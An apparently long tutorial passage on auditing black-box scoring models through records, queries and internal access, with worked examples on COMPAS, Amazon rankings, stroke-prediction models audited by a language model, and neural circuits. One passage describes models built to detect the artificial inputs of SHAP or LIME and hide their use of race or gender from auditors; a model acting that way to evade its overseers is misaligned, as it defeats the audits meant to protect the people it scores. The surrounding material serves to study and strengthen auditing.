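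For example, suppose the inputs (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6) have recorded scores of 30, 30 and 70, and each rule in the table below predicts 20, 40 and 60. Each rule is then 10 points off in every row and has a loss of 100, which we assume the auditor accepts as a good fit. To shuffle x1, the auditor replaces each row's x1 with the x1 of each other row. Under 10·x1, the predictions for the first row become 40 and 60, with squared errors of 100 and 900. The average squared error over all three rows is 900.

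| Rule | Original loss | Loss with x1 shuffled | Reliance on x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10·x2 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 5·x1 + 5·x2 | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| 10·x1 | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| 100·x1 − 90·x2 | 100 | 80,100 | 801 |

For the first three rules, reliance ranges from 1 to 9. Adding the fourth rule raises the upper end to 801, although that rule makes the same predictions for the recorded inputs. An auditor with these records therefore cannot tell whether the black box ignores x1 or depends on it heavily.

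Shuffling also creates inputs such as (6,2), which are not in the table and may be impossible in practice. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version that exchanges values only between rows that match on all other features. In this example, rows with the same x2 also have the same x1, so the exchange changes nothing and all four rules have a conditional reliance of 1. The conditional version measures how much a model relies on information that only the shuffled feature provides. It is hard to estimate from tables with many columns, because few rows match on all the other features.

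### How much COMPAS could rely on race and sex

Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to the COMPAS records from Broward County. They used kernel models, a flexible class that predicts a person's score from the person's similarity to a set of reference cases. Among the models that predicted the COMPAS score well, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. To account for chance in who was in the data, they repeated the analysis on random resamples of the rows (the bootstrap), which gave an interval of 1.00 to 1.73.

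The lower end means that some well-fitting models ignore race and sex, so the range does not establish that COMPAS depends on either. This is consistent with Rudin and colleagues' finding that they could predict the scores almost as well without race. The upper end allows moderate reliance but excludes heavy reliance, because no well-fitting model in the class would have twice the loss if race and sex were uninformative. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

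These conclusions apply to COMPAS only if the class of kernel models contains at least one well-fitting model that relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS. COMPAS itself does not have to be a kernel model. The records cannot show whether the class contains such a model.

The choice of class can also change the lower end of the range. In the previous section's example of a score that falls along a curve with age, a straight-line model fitted perfectly once it added ten points for black defendants. Without race, the best straight line is off by 5 points for every defendant. With a strict tolerance, every straight-line model in the Rashomon set therefore uses race, but if the class also allows curves, the set includes a model that fits perfectly without it. An auditor who uses only straight lines could wrongly conclude that the score must depend on race.

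### Comparing scores with outcomes

Some tables also record what happened later, such as whether a borrower defaulted. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) trains two models on the same rows and features. The substitute predicts the black box's score, and an *outcome model* predicts the real outcome. Both are additive, which means that each prediction is a sum of contributions. Each feature contributes through its own curve, and pairs of features can contribute jointly. The auditor can then compare the two models' curves for age, for example, to see where the black box may assign more risk than the outcomes justify.

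The researchers first tried substitute models on two scores they already knew something about. One came from a simple published formula that estimates the risk that someone stopped by New York police is carrying a weapon. The formula gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. They applied it to 126,457 stops and trained a substitute on the resulting scores, using 40 features. The substitute recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features a weight of zero.

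The second score was the Chicago Police's rating of people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The substitute gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. In both tests, the table apparently contained every important feature the score used, so the substitute did not need proxies.

The COMPAS records lack many questionnaire answers. The substitute model fitted to them assigned more risk to African American defendants, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes suggested. But it imitated COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A linear model and a random forest did no better. By comparison, the substitute for the Chicago score had a typical error of about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 500.

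Tan and colleagues concluded that missing features were a bigger problem for the substitute's fit than the number of people in the data. When they added about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, the error fell only from 2.00 to 1.98. When they trained the substitute on just 1,000 people, the error rose only to 2.1.

They also proposed a test for missing features. Suppose COMPAS adds points for unemployment, unemployed people are arrested more often, and the table does not include employment. For unemployed defendants, the substitute will tend to predict too low a score, and the outcome model too low a risk of arrest. An auditor can look for missing features by checking whether the two models' errors are correlated. For COMPAS, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the police stops, the Chicago score and a score from the online lender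 Lending Club, the correlations were at or close to zero.

The test can find only features that both affect the score and help to predict the outcome. If a lender scored people partly by their star sign, the substitute would make errors, but star sign would not help to predict the outcome, so the two models' errors would probably be uncorrelated. A correlation can also have another cause, such as a nonlinear effect of age that neither model can fit. This is less likely for COMPAS, because the random forest, which can fit nonlinear effects, fitted no better.

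As with ProPublica's regression, the weight of race in the substitute doesn't show that COMPAS depends on race, because race may stand in for the missing answers. Tan and colleagues list several other possible explanations for the differences they found between the substitute and the outcome model, including small groups in the data and a black box that is simpler than the outcome model. They say that choosing between these explanations requires further testing.

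The substitute's error of 2 points also affects how to read the upper limit of 1.56. Reliance is the loss after shuffling divided by the original loss, so the larger the original loss, the more a feature can change the predictions before its reliance looks high. Suppose Fisher and colleagues' models were off by a similar amount, with an average squared error of 4. At a reliance of 1.56, shuffling would then add 2.24 to the loss. In a simple additive model, a yes-or-no feature that applies to half the people would add this much if it changed the prediction by 2.1 points. Race and sex would share this effect, but 2 points on a ten-point scale could still matter a great deal to a defendant.

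### Rule of Thumb

Rawal and colleagues propose Rule of Thumb as a way to avoid the choice between substitutes. It needs only records, which makes it attractive to regulators who, under the EU's AI Act, can often examine a system's data but not send it new inputs. For a numerical score, its formula is

score ≈ G + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Here G is the best guess without any information about the person or product, and each f is the adjustment for one feature. When the software randomly hides a feature during fitting, it drops that feature's term from the sum, so the finished formula can give a rough estimate from any subset of the features.

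When the method analysed the Amazon records, the brand usually ranked first and "sold by Amazon" often ranked second. "Sold by Amazon" had also ranked second in two of the three logistic regressions used as substitutes, although Rawal and colleagues present its ranking as an insight that the substitutes had not shown. They also present it as a possible sign that Amazon favours products it sells itself over those of other merchants.

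Hiding features can give weight to one that the black box ignores. Suppose an invented ranking score is +10 for Amazon brands and −10 for other brands, whoever sells them. Half the products are Amazon brands, Amazon sells half of all products, and the answers to the two questions match in 90 per cent of the rows. The auditor codes yes as +1 and no as −1 and fits a weighted sum by least squares, with different chances of showing each feature:

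| Chance of showing each feature | Weight of brand | Weight of seller |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (nothing hidden) | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.8 |

When the brand is hidden, the seller is a good clue to it, so giving the seller some weight reduces the error. If the software shows each feature half the time, the seller gets more than half as much weight as the brand, even though changing the seller would never change the score.

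This meets the method's own standard, because knowing the seller does help predict the score. But it leaves at least two explanations for the Amazon finding. The ranking may use the seller, or the seller may be a proxy for the brand or for something missing from the table, such as delivery times.

The additive formula in Rule of Thumb is itself a substitute model, because the auditor fits it to imitate recorded scores. Rawal and colleagues claim that the method does not depend on a mimic, and that companies therefore cannot dismiss its results as a product of the mimic the auditor chose. But the auditor still has to choose how often to hide features and what shape each term takes, either a straight line or a line combined with bell-shaped curves. In the example, changing only how often features were hidden raised the seller's weight from 1.7 to 4.8.

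Under mild conditions, the fitting problem has a single best solution, so two auditors who make the same choices will get the same result. This makes it harder for an auditor to pick a convenient model than when choosing one substitute from many, but the result may still not describe how Amazon ranks products.

Rule of Thumb is also less vulnerable to one kind of deception. A company that expects an audit with SHAP or LIME can build a model that uses race or gender for real people but switches to an irrelevant feature when it detects the artificial inputs these methods create. Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments with such models. Rule of Thumb ranked race or gender first for at least 89 per cent of people in every experiment. SHAP and LIME did so for at most 5 per cent in nine of the ten, and for 35 per cent in the other. In eight of the experiments, however, the irrelevant features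 were artificial columns, so these experiments tested whether the method could find a feature the model used, but not whether it would wrongly credit a strong proxy.

A fitted formula can give a feature a low weight even when the score depends on it. Suppose a score is high when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature predicts the score on its own, so an additive formula gives both a weight of zero, even though they fully determine the score.

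Rawal and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the method's limitations, but the appendix mostly discusses regulation. There they state that the method makes no causal assumptions, yet also claim that auditors can use it to infer "how" a service makes recommendations or "why" it behaves as it does. The second claim goes too far, because a proxy can predict a recommendation without influencing it. Their legal argument is stronger. Competition law does not always require proof of causation, and where it doesn't, a regulator may be able to use a predictive pattern as evidence without knowing whether the ranking takes the seller into account.

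### Fitting several forms and reporting the range

An auditor who has only records can still use substitute models to find out which claims depend on the choice of model. First, they should set aside some rows for testing, decide how large an error still counts as a good fit, and add a column of random numbers. They should then fit several forms, such as a weighted sum, an additive model with curves, a model with interactions and a random forest, and drop any that exceed the error limit on the test rows. If all of them exceed it, as they might for COMPAS, the table probably lacks important features, and the auditor should be wary of explaining any of the substitutes.

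For each claim about a feature, the auditor should look for a well-fitting model that contradicts it. The simplest way is to refit each form without the feature. If the fit hardly changes, the records do not show that the black box uses the feature. Calculating model class reliance is a more thorough search, and Fisher and colleagues give methods for linear and kernel models, but not for neural networks. The auditor should report the lowest and highest values with the model class and the tolerance, because the range means little without them.

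Auditors should drop claims that hold in only one form of substitute model. In the Amazon audit, reviews rank second only in the forests, and "sold by Amazon" ranks second only in the logistic regressions and Rule of Thumb. Rule of Thumb adds little independent support because its formula closely resembles logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, so both claims about second place should be dropped.

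In all five substitutes, the brand is the best predictor among the recorded features. But all five lack any feature that Amazon uses but the reporters could not collect. If Amazon ranked products by recent sales, for example, and its own brands sold well, the brand could be the best predictor in every substitute without affecting Amazon's ranking. To find out whether the brand affects the ranking, an auditor would need to see how Amazon ranks the same product under a different brand.

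## Testing a group by sending the model new inputs

An auditor who can query the model can test inputs that are not in the table. The most informative inputs are those for which the candidate rules predict different scores.

If the model returns 60 for (6,2), only 10·x1 and 10·max(x1, x2) remain of the four rules that fit (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6). The auditor then queries (2,6), for which 10·x1 gives 20 and the maximum rule gives 60. No single query is certain to separate all four rules, because the maximum rule always agrees with either 10·x1 or 10·x2.

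Yadav and colleagues describe a general version of this procedure for a finite list of candidate models. At each step, the auditor chooses the query whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most candidates. The auditor can stop once the audit question has the same answer for all the remaining candidates, even if several are left. For example, starting with (2,6) and receiving 60 would have left 10·x2 and the maximum rule. Both depend on x2, so an auditor who only wanted to know whether x2 matters could have stopped there.

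The procedure works only if the actual rule is on the list. The formula 10·x1 + (x1 − x2)(x1 + x2 − 8) matches 10·x1 on all three records and both queries, but gives 64 instead of 60 for (6,4). Queries, like records, leave some inputs untested, but the auditor can choose which inputs to query.

### The group test

An auditor can test a group by making the same change to every member's inputs and comparing how much each score changes. The lender's applicants aged 24 and 25 both scored 600, but two more years of employment add 40 points to the first applicant's score and 0 to the second's. The group fails the test, so the auditor cannot report that the lender scored the two applicants for the same reasons. If the model has a random element, the auditor should repeat each query and compare averages.

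A group can also fail because its members started from different values. Suppose everyone's score is 60 at age 20, 30 at age 30 and 20 at age 40. Adding ten years lowers a 20-year-old's score by 30 points and a 30-year-old's by only 10, although the same curve applies to both. To avoid this, the auditor can give every member the same series of ages, such as 20, 30 and 40, and compare the resulting curves.

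Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced plots of such curves, called individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, with one curve per row. If the model simply adds the feature's effect to everything else,

score = g(feature) + h(all other features)

then all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Shifting them to start at the same point makes them coincide. If they still spread apart, the feature's effect depends on the other features.

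In one of their examples, a random forest predicted median home prices in Boston census tracts. As the researchers raised the average age of the homes, the predicted price rose for some tracts and fell for others, and the curves diverged by up to about 14 per cent of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested why. Age tended to raise the predicted price where homes had more rooms than the median, and to lower it where they had fewer. A failed test can therefore suggest how to split the group.

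A group that passes has shown only that its members respond alike to the changes tried. Suppose an auditor tests two applicants to the same lender, aged 22 and 24, who both have five years of employment and four years of credit history:

| Change to the application | Applicant aged 22 | Applicant aged 24 |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of employment | +20 | +20 |
| One more year of credit history | 0 | 0 |
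| One year older | 0 | 0 |
| One year older, with one more year of credit history | 0 | +75 |

The group passes all three tests that change a single feature. The older applicant's score stays the same even when she turns 25, because both halves of the lender's rule happen to give her 600 points. The difference appears only when the auditor changes two features at once. A model with 25 features has 300 pairs of features and 2,300 sets of three, each with many possible values, so an auditor can try only a small fraction of the combinations.

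A pass is also evidence about dependence only, since queries cannot reveal internal computation.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Many audits report an average response instead of the individual ones. The *partial dependence plot* is a common example. For each value v of a feature, the auditor gives that value to all N rows, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the scores:

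PD(v) = (1/N) × [f(v, rest of row 1) + … + f(v, rest of row N)]

The result is the average of the ICE curves. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the danger with 1,000 artificial rows in which the outcome, apart from random noise, is

0.2·x1 − 5·x2 if x3 is negative, and 0.2·x1 + 5·x2 otherwise

A model trained on these rows had a roughly flat partial dependence curve for x2, as if x2 hardly mattered. The ICE plot showed one set of lines rising and another falling, because raising x2 has opposite effects on the two halves of the data.

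Engineers have the same problem when they test which inputs drive a simulation. In the Morris method, they change one input at a time from many starting points and take the mean and standard deviation of the responses. If half the responses are +5 and half are −5, the mean is zero. Averaging their absolute values instead, a standard remedy described in *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), gives 5. The standard deviation, also 5 here, is a further sign that the input interacts with others or has a curved effect.

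An auditor who reports a group's average response should therefore also report the smallest and largest responses. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends showing ICE plots next to partial dependence plots, or drawing a separate partial dependence plot for each level of a second feature.

Some researchers use the model's responses to form the groups. *RHALE* (2023) cites methods that cluster similar ICE curves, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) proposes dividing the inputs into regions in which the model behaves uniformly. Such groups support claims about the model better than groups of people with similar feature values do. But they automatically pass the group test on the changes used to form them, so the auditor has to test them on other changes.

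### Inputs that no applicant could have

Changing one feature at a time can create inputs that describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment. The model will usually still return a score for them. A partial dependence plot averages these scores with those of realistic inputs.

Suppose the model is 100·x1 − 90·x2 and the table contains (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6). The partial dependence on x1 is −160 at x1 = 2, 40 at x1 = 4 and 240 at x1 = 6, but the three recorded scores are 20, 40 and 60. The partial dependence plot correctly shows that raising x1 alone by one adds 100 points. However, it predicts the recorded scores less accurately than guessing their average of 40 every time.

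Something similar happened with a real dataset in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which compares explanation methods by how well a model's predictions can be rebuilt from them. For one model, the predictions rebuilt from partial dependence were far worse than using the model's average prediction for every input. The researchers excluded the dataset because this one result dominated their averages. They acknowledge that this removed evidence for their thesis that how much an explanation can convey depends less on the method than on how strongly the inputs depend on each other.

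ICE plots have the same weakness because they use the same artificial inputs. An auditor can reduce the problem by keeping each change within the range found among similar rows. In a bike-rental example, *GRANITE* (2026) compares partial dependence with an average that uses only realistic combinations of features. The two differed much less when calculated separately within smaller regions than when calculated over the whole dataset.

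Unrealistic inputs can still be useful. The query (6,2) could distinguish between the rules because it was unlike anything in the records. An auditor should report such results as facts about the formula, and use realistic inputs to support claims about how the model treats actual applicants. A developer can also design a model so that its outputs on artificial inputs don't reflect how it treats real cases.

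### Counterfactuals and the weights of a linear rule

Some organisations explain a decision with a *counterfactual*, the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. An auditor can use a single counterfactual to check whether a linear classifier uses a given feature and to work out the ratios between all the feature weights.

Suppose a lender uses the weighted sum 400 + 5 × income + 2 × age and approves scores of at least 680. Applicant A, with an income of 42 and an age of 34, scores 678. Raising income by 1 adds 5 points and raising age by 1 adds 2, but a step of length 1 that raises both in the ratio 5 to 2 adds about 5.4, more than a step of that length in any other direction. The shortest step that gains the missing 2 points therefore has the same ratio, raising income by about 0.345 and age by about 0.138.

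The counterfactual gives the auditor one point on the boundary between approval and refusal, and the direction at right angles to that boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is enough to recover the whole boundary, and that the result also holds for logistic regression. The counterfactual does not reveal the weights themselves, because a lender with weights of 10 and 4, and a cut-off adjusted to match, would make exactly the same decisions.

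The distance the lender uses to find the nearest input matters here too. If it is the sum of the changes in the features, the smallest change that gains A 2 points is to raise income by 0.4 and leave age alone. An auditor who assumed the usual straight-line distance would wrongly conclude that age has no weight. For distances like this sum, Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough to recover a model with p features, so a model with 25 features may require 26.

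The method fails for rules that are not linear. Suppose the lender that switches rules at age 25 approves scores of at least 650. Its 24-year-old applicant has 600 points and would need 2.5 more years of employment to reach 650. She would also reach 650 if she were 25 and had eight more months of credit history. If each year counts as one unit, this second input is 1.2 units away rather than 2.5, so it is the counterfactual. It leaves employment unchanged, although each year of employment adds 20 points to her current score.

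An auditor can check for this by requesting counterfactuals for several applicants. If the model is linear and the lender uses straight-line distance, the feature changes have the same ratios for every applicant. The lender's 25-year-old applicant would need only the eight months of credit history and no change in age, so the two counterfactuals together rule out a linear model. Several counterfactuals with the same ratios do not prove that the model is linear, since they may all lead to the same straight part of a boundary that bends elsewhere.

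The auditor also depends on the lender to supply the correct counterfactual. Yadav and colleagues suggest querying the model with the counterfactual to confirm that the decision changes, then sampling points closer to the original input to see whether any of them also change it.

### Decisions that do not move

When a model returns only yes or no, most changes to the inputs have no visible effect. If the lender announces only its decisions, the auditor sees that the applicants aged 24 and 25 are both refused. With two more years of employment, they would score 640 and 600 and still be refused, so the group passes a test that it failed when the auditor could see the scores.

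The auditor can instead measure how large a change each applicant needs to get the opposite decision. The younger applicant needs 2.5 more years of employment, while no amount of employment changes the decision for the older one. To find the 2.5 years, the auditor can start with an interval from zero to ten additional years, where ten are enough to change the decision. The auditor then tests five years and keeps halving the interval that contains the change. Seven of these queries narrow the answer to within a month, provided that the decision changes only once in the original interval.

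Random testing is much slower than testing guided by the model's decision paths. Yadav and colleagues trained decision trees on several datasets and counted the queries needed to discover that a tree used a particular feature. In one tree for credit default, 20 of the 1,030 nodes used the person's sex. Random tests took 905 queries on average to find a case in which changing only the sex changed the decision, while the researchers' method took 54. Their method requires the model's owner to disclose the path through the tree behind each decision. The auditor then changes a value on that path to reach a branch that earlier queries have not explored. In the worst case, the number of queries this method needs grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

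### Rare rules and the number of queries

Suppose a model applies a special rule to a share p of inputs. The probability that n random queries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share of inputs covered by the rule | Chance that 1,000 queries all miss it | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00004 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | about 30,000 |

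Finding no sign of a rule in 1,000 random queries is therefore only weak evidence against it if the rule covers one input in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws inputs from the population in which the rule covers that share. A rule for widowed farmers under 30 may cover 0.1 per cent of real applicants but a different share of the auditor's inputs if the auditor picks age, occupation and marital status independently.

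An auditor can trigger the rule without noticing. If the rule deducts 50 points, the auditor might receive a score of 630, which looks like any other. To recognise it as unusual, the auditor needs something to compare it with, such as the score of an otherwise identical applicant to whom the rule does not apply.

Systematic tests also use up queries quickly. According to *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014), changing each of d features once from R starting points takes R × (d + 1) queries. For 100 applicants and 25 features, that is 2,600 queries, and testing each pair of features once per applicant would add 30,000. *CAFÉ* (2025) points out that prediction services often charge per query or limit the number of queries. Its method for testing whether a model has "unlearned" what its developer tried to remove used between 6,240 and 31,200 queries for 240 test cases.

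An auditor can use fewer queries by fitting a substitute model to well-chosen ones. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) measured how much each of ten inputs contributed to the variation in a materials simulation's output. A substitute fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same results as a method that used two million runs of the simulation. But these results concern overall variation, and a substitute can still miss a rare rule. With 1,000 random queries, an auditor would expect to hit a rule that covers 0.1 per cent of inputs only once, and the substitute would probably smooth over that one output.

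### Influence through proxies

The group test can only change features that the model receives. If a lender's model has no column for race, the auditor cannot change the race on an application, although the model may still use proxies for race. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulate a similar problem in hiring. In their artificial population of 2,000 job seekers, experience grows with age at a different rate for each gender, and one model uses only experience to predict who gets an interview. That model's partial dependence plot can show the effect of experience, but not how gender affected people's experience.

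The simulation also included a problem outside the model. Only 23 per cent of one gender applied for the job, compared with 63 per cent of the other, so the training data did not represent the population. Hansen and Loftus conclude that auditors must also examine the sources of the data and causes in the real world, and they question whether black-box methods are valid for high-stakes audits. Their examples show that these methods can miss unfairness, but not how often. Their objection is weaker if the auditor only wants to know how a score responds to the features it uses, because queries measure that directly.

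Adler and colleagues developed a method for detecting indirect influence. To measure the influence of race, they alter the other features until none of them can be used to predict race, and then run the model on the altered data. If the incomes in one group are 20, 30 and 40, and in the other 40, 50 and 60, the method gives the lowest earner in each group an income of 30, the middle earner 40 and the highest earner 50. Income then can't be used to predict a person's group, but people keep their rank within their group. The more the model's accuracy falls, or the more its decisions change, the greater the influence of race, whether direct or through proxies.

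The researchers tried this on 6,000 artificial items with three related features. Feature A was the item's row number, B was twice A, and C was −A. They trained a decision tree that used only A and classified every item correctly. The table compares their method with an earlier one that scrambles features directly. The scores are the share of decisions that stayed the same, where 0.50 is no better than tossing a coin:

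| Feature removed | Direct method | Adler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random numbers | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| A constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both columns are correct. Changing B alone never changes a decision, so the tree does not depend on B, but B carries the same information as A. Finding out what the tree would do if B changed requires the direct method, while checking whether a lender has replaced race with a proxy requires the indirect one.

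The indirect method alters the other features one at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all the influence of race. Zip code and occupation may together reveal race even after the method has made each uninformative by itself. A large indirect influence also does not prove that the lender did anything wrong, since a legitimate feature such as income may be correlated with race. The auditor can use the result to decide which of the model's features to examine further.

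### An audit of 32 stroke models through queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well an auditor can find faults, through queries alone, in models trained on real patient data. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people, and trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up the effects of single features and some pairs of features. Each kind predicted two outcomes from 25 clinical features: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months.

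This gave them eight clean models. They made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models, and planted one flaw in every copy:

- The model predicts too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular loss of vision.
- An established risk factor, such as age, has the opposite of its normal effect.
- The risk jumps up or down at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

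In the first and third kinds, the flaw changes the model's *log-odds* (the logarithm of the odds it gives the outcome) by 1. A decrease of 1 lowers a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. It could write code that sent inputs to a stroke model and received predictions, but it could not see the model's internals. It audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions. Liu and Yang did not tell the auditor that they had planted flaws, although the prompt described the three kinds of problem to look for. They set the rules for judging the results before any session began, and a program applied those rules.

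Astra first had to write a substitute for each model. The substitutes had an average R² of 0.976, so they reproduced 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' log-odds on patients the models had not been trained on. A simpler substitute fitted by an analyst reached 0.959. In a side test, access to the weights of two networks made little difference. Astra's substitutes had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, which is too many for a doctor to grasp quickly. A substitute can also miss a rare rule and still have a high R². If the log-odds had a variance of 1, missing a rule that shifts them by 1 for one patient in a thousand would lower R² by only about 0.001.

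Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 sessions on flawed models. All three misses were on the model in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, which was the smallest effect they reversed. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so they count as 24 independent trials rather than 72, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is 80 to 99 per cent.

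Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. The script therefore had an advantage over Astra, which had to devise its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge. Still, an auditor who knows what kind of flaw to expect may not need a language model to find it.

Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655, or 60 per cent, failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10 per cent to fail. The check required the reported effect to exist on average across patients and, for steps and subgroups, to have a size of at least 0.25 in log-odds. After seeing the results, the researchers went back to the models to find out what the failed reports described:

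| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

On this reading, most of the failed reports described something real but small. The 79 reports in the third row illustrate the problem with averages, because the check for steps used partial dependence, which can hide a jump that affects only some patients. But Liu and Yang chose the categories and their limits after seeing the replies, so the table is a plausible explanation of the failures, not a second test that Astra passed. Even on this reading, about one report in seven described something the researchers could not find.

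The order of the reports helped only when there was a planted flaw to find. In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, the planted flaw came first on the list. But Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models. In six of those sessions the first problem listed passed the check, and in eleven the researchers could not find it in the model. An auditor with a real model does not know whether there is a flaw to find, so they have to check even the first report.

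Liu and Yang suggest letting the language model propose problems and having a program check each one on the audited model before a person reads it. An auditor can treat a group found in a table the same way, as a proposal to test with new queries. The auditor should decide in advance how large an effect matters and what share of people it must affect, because the 60 per cent failure rate came partly from a check that tested averages when many of the reports were not about averages.

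A correct description of a model may still be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models as unexpected. Only 11 per cent of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of features. Beyond the well-known risk factors, much of what a flexible model contains is noise, and an accurate audit will report that noise too.

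The planted flaws were easier to find than many real ones would be. The subgroups contained 6 to 13 per cent of the training patients. The rarest flaw changed the predictions for 1 per cent of patients, but the change was very large and involved a single feature, whether the patient was unconscious. Liu and Yang tested one language model on one well-known dataset. They note that their study does not show what Astra would find if the prompt did not name the kinds of flaw.

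## What access to the model's internals adds

Queries can show how a model's scores depend on its inputs, but not how the model calculates those scores. An auditor with internal access can see which parts of the model respond to each input, and can switch parts off or change their values to find out what they do. The auditor can then group inputs by what happens inside the model instead of by age, income or score.

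### Grouping inputs by internal activity

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, grouped images in this way. One of their networks recognised handwritten digits. For each image, they used LRP, the attribution method whose results differed between two orders of multiplication, to give every neuron a share of the credit for the output. In each layer, they picked the neurons with the most credit until these accounted for 80 per cent of the output. The neurons picked in all the layers form the image's path.

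On average, a path contained about 13 per cent of the neurons in a layer. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, the network changed its answer for 96 per cent of the training images. Setting all the other neurons to zero changed the answer for only 2 per cent.

The researchers then took all the images that the network had put in the same class and clustered them by path. To compare two paths, they divided the number of neurons on both paths by the number on either, and averaged the result over the layers. They did the same with four other networks:

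| Network | Same cluster | Same class, different clusters | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| General photographs, 12 layers | 0.524 | 0.260 | 0.232 |
| General photographs, VGG16 design | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| House numbers | 0.524 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.546 | 0.331 | 0.322 |

In the digit network, two images of a 4 from different clusters were, on average, no more alike inside the network than images of two different digits, even though the network labeled both as 4. An auditor who saw only the labels would have grouped them together.

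The difference between the first two columns comes partly from the method, because clustering groups similar paths and would produce some difference even if the paths varied at random. In a more informative test, Xie and colleagues found the neurons that were on more than 80 per cent of each cluster's paths and set them to zero for every image in the cluster. This changed 79 per cent of the answers with one cluster per digit and 94 per cent with four. Some of the increase may come from switching off slightly more neurons, but it suggests that images in the smaller clusters relied on the same neurons to a greater extent.

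The clusters were probably very unequal in size, with most images of a digit in one large cluster and the less typical ones in the others. The average similarity between all images of the same digit was 0.628. If the four clusters were equal, only about a quarter of the pairs would share a cluster, and the average would be about 0.46. This comparison assumes that the study calculated its averages from the same sample.

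Images in the same cluster also tended to look alike. One cluster of 4s resembled 9s. In language models, inputs that look almost the same can use different parts of the network. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For every sentence that the language model GPT-2 Small completed correctly, they traced the circuit, or set of connected parts, that produced the answer. The circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names, with sentences that begin with "Mary and John" in one and those that begin with "John and Mary" in the other. The wording of the rest of the sentence made no clear difference.

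### Testing whether the groups are real

Two inputs can have different circuits without the difference mattering. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, therefore checked whether a circuit found on one set of inputs also works on another. They kept the circuit as it was and replaced the activity in the rest of the model with activity from a different prompt. They then measured how strongly the model still preferred the right answer to a wrong one:

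faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − baseline) ÷ (preference of the full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference that remains when the whole circuit is replaced too. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline.

The first tests gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, two unrelated tasks. One was simple addition. In the other, the prompt listed the object in each box and asked what one of the boxes contained.

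| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mix of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, so the model handles the tasks differently. But the circuit from the mixed prompts works well on both, so someone who didn't know that the prompts contained two tasks might report a single mechanism. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 98 per cent are also in one or both of the separate circuits. Pooling the inputs hid a difference between them, just as averaging can hide opposite effects.

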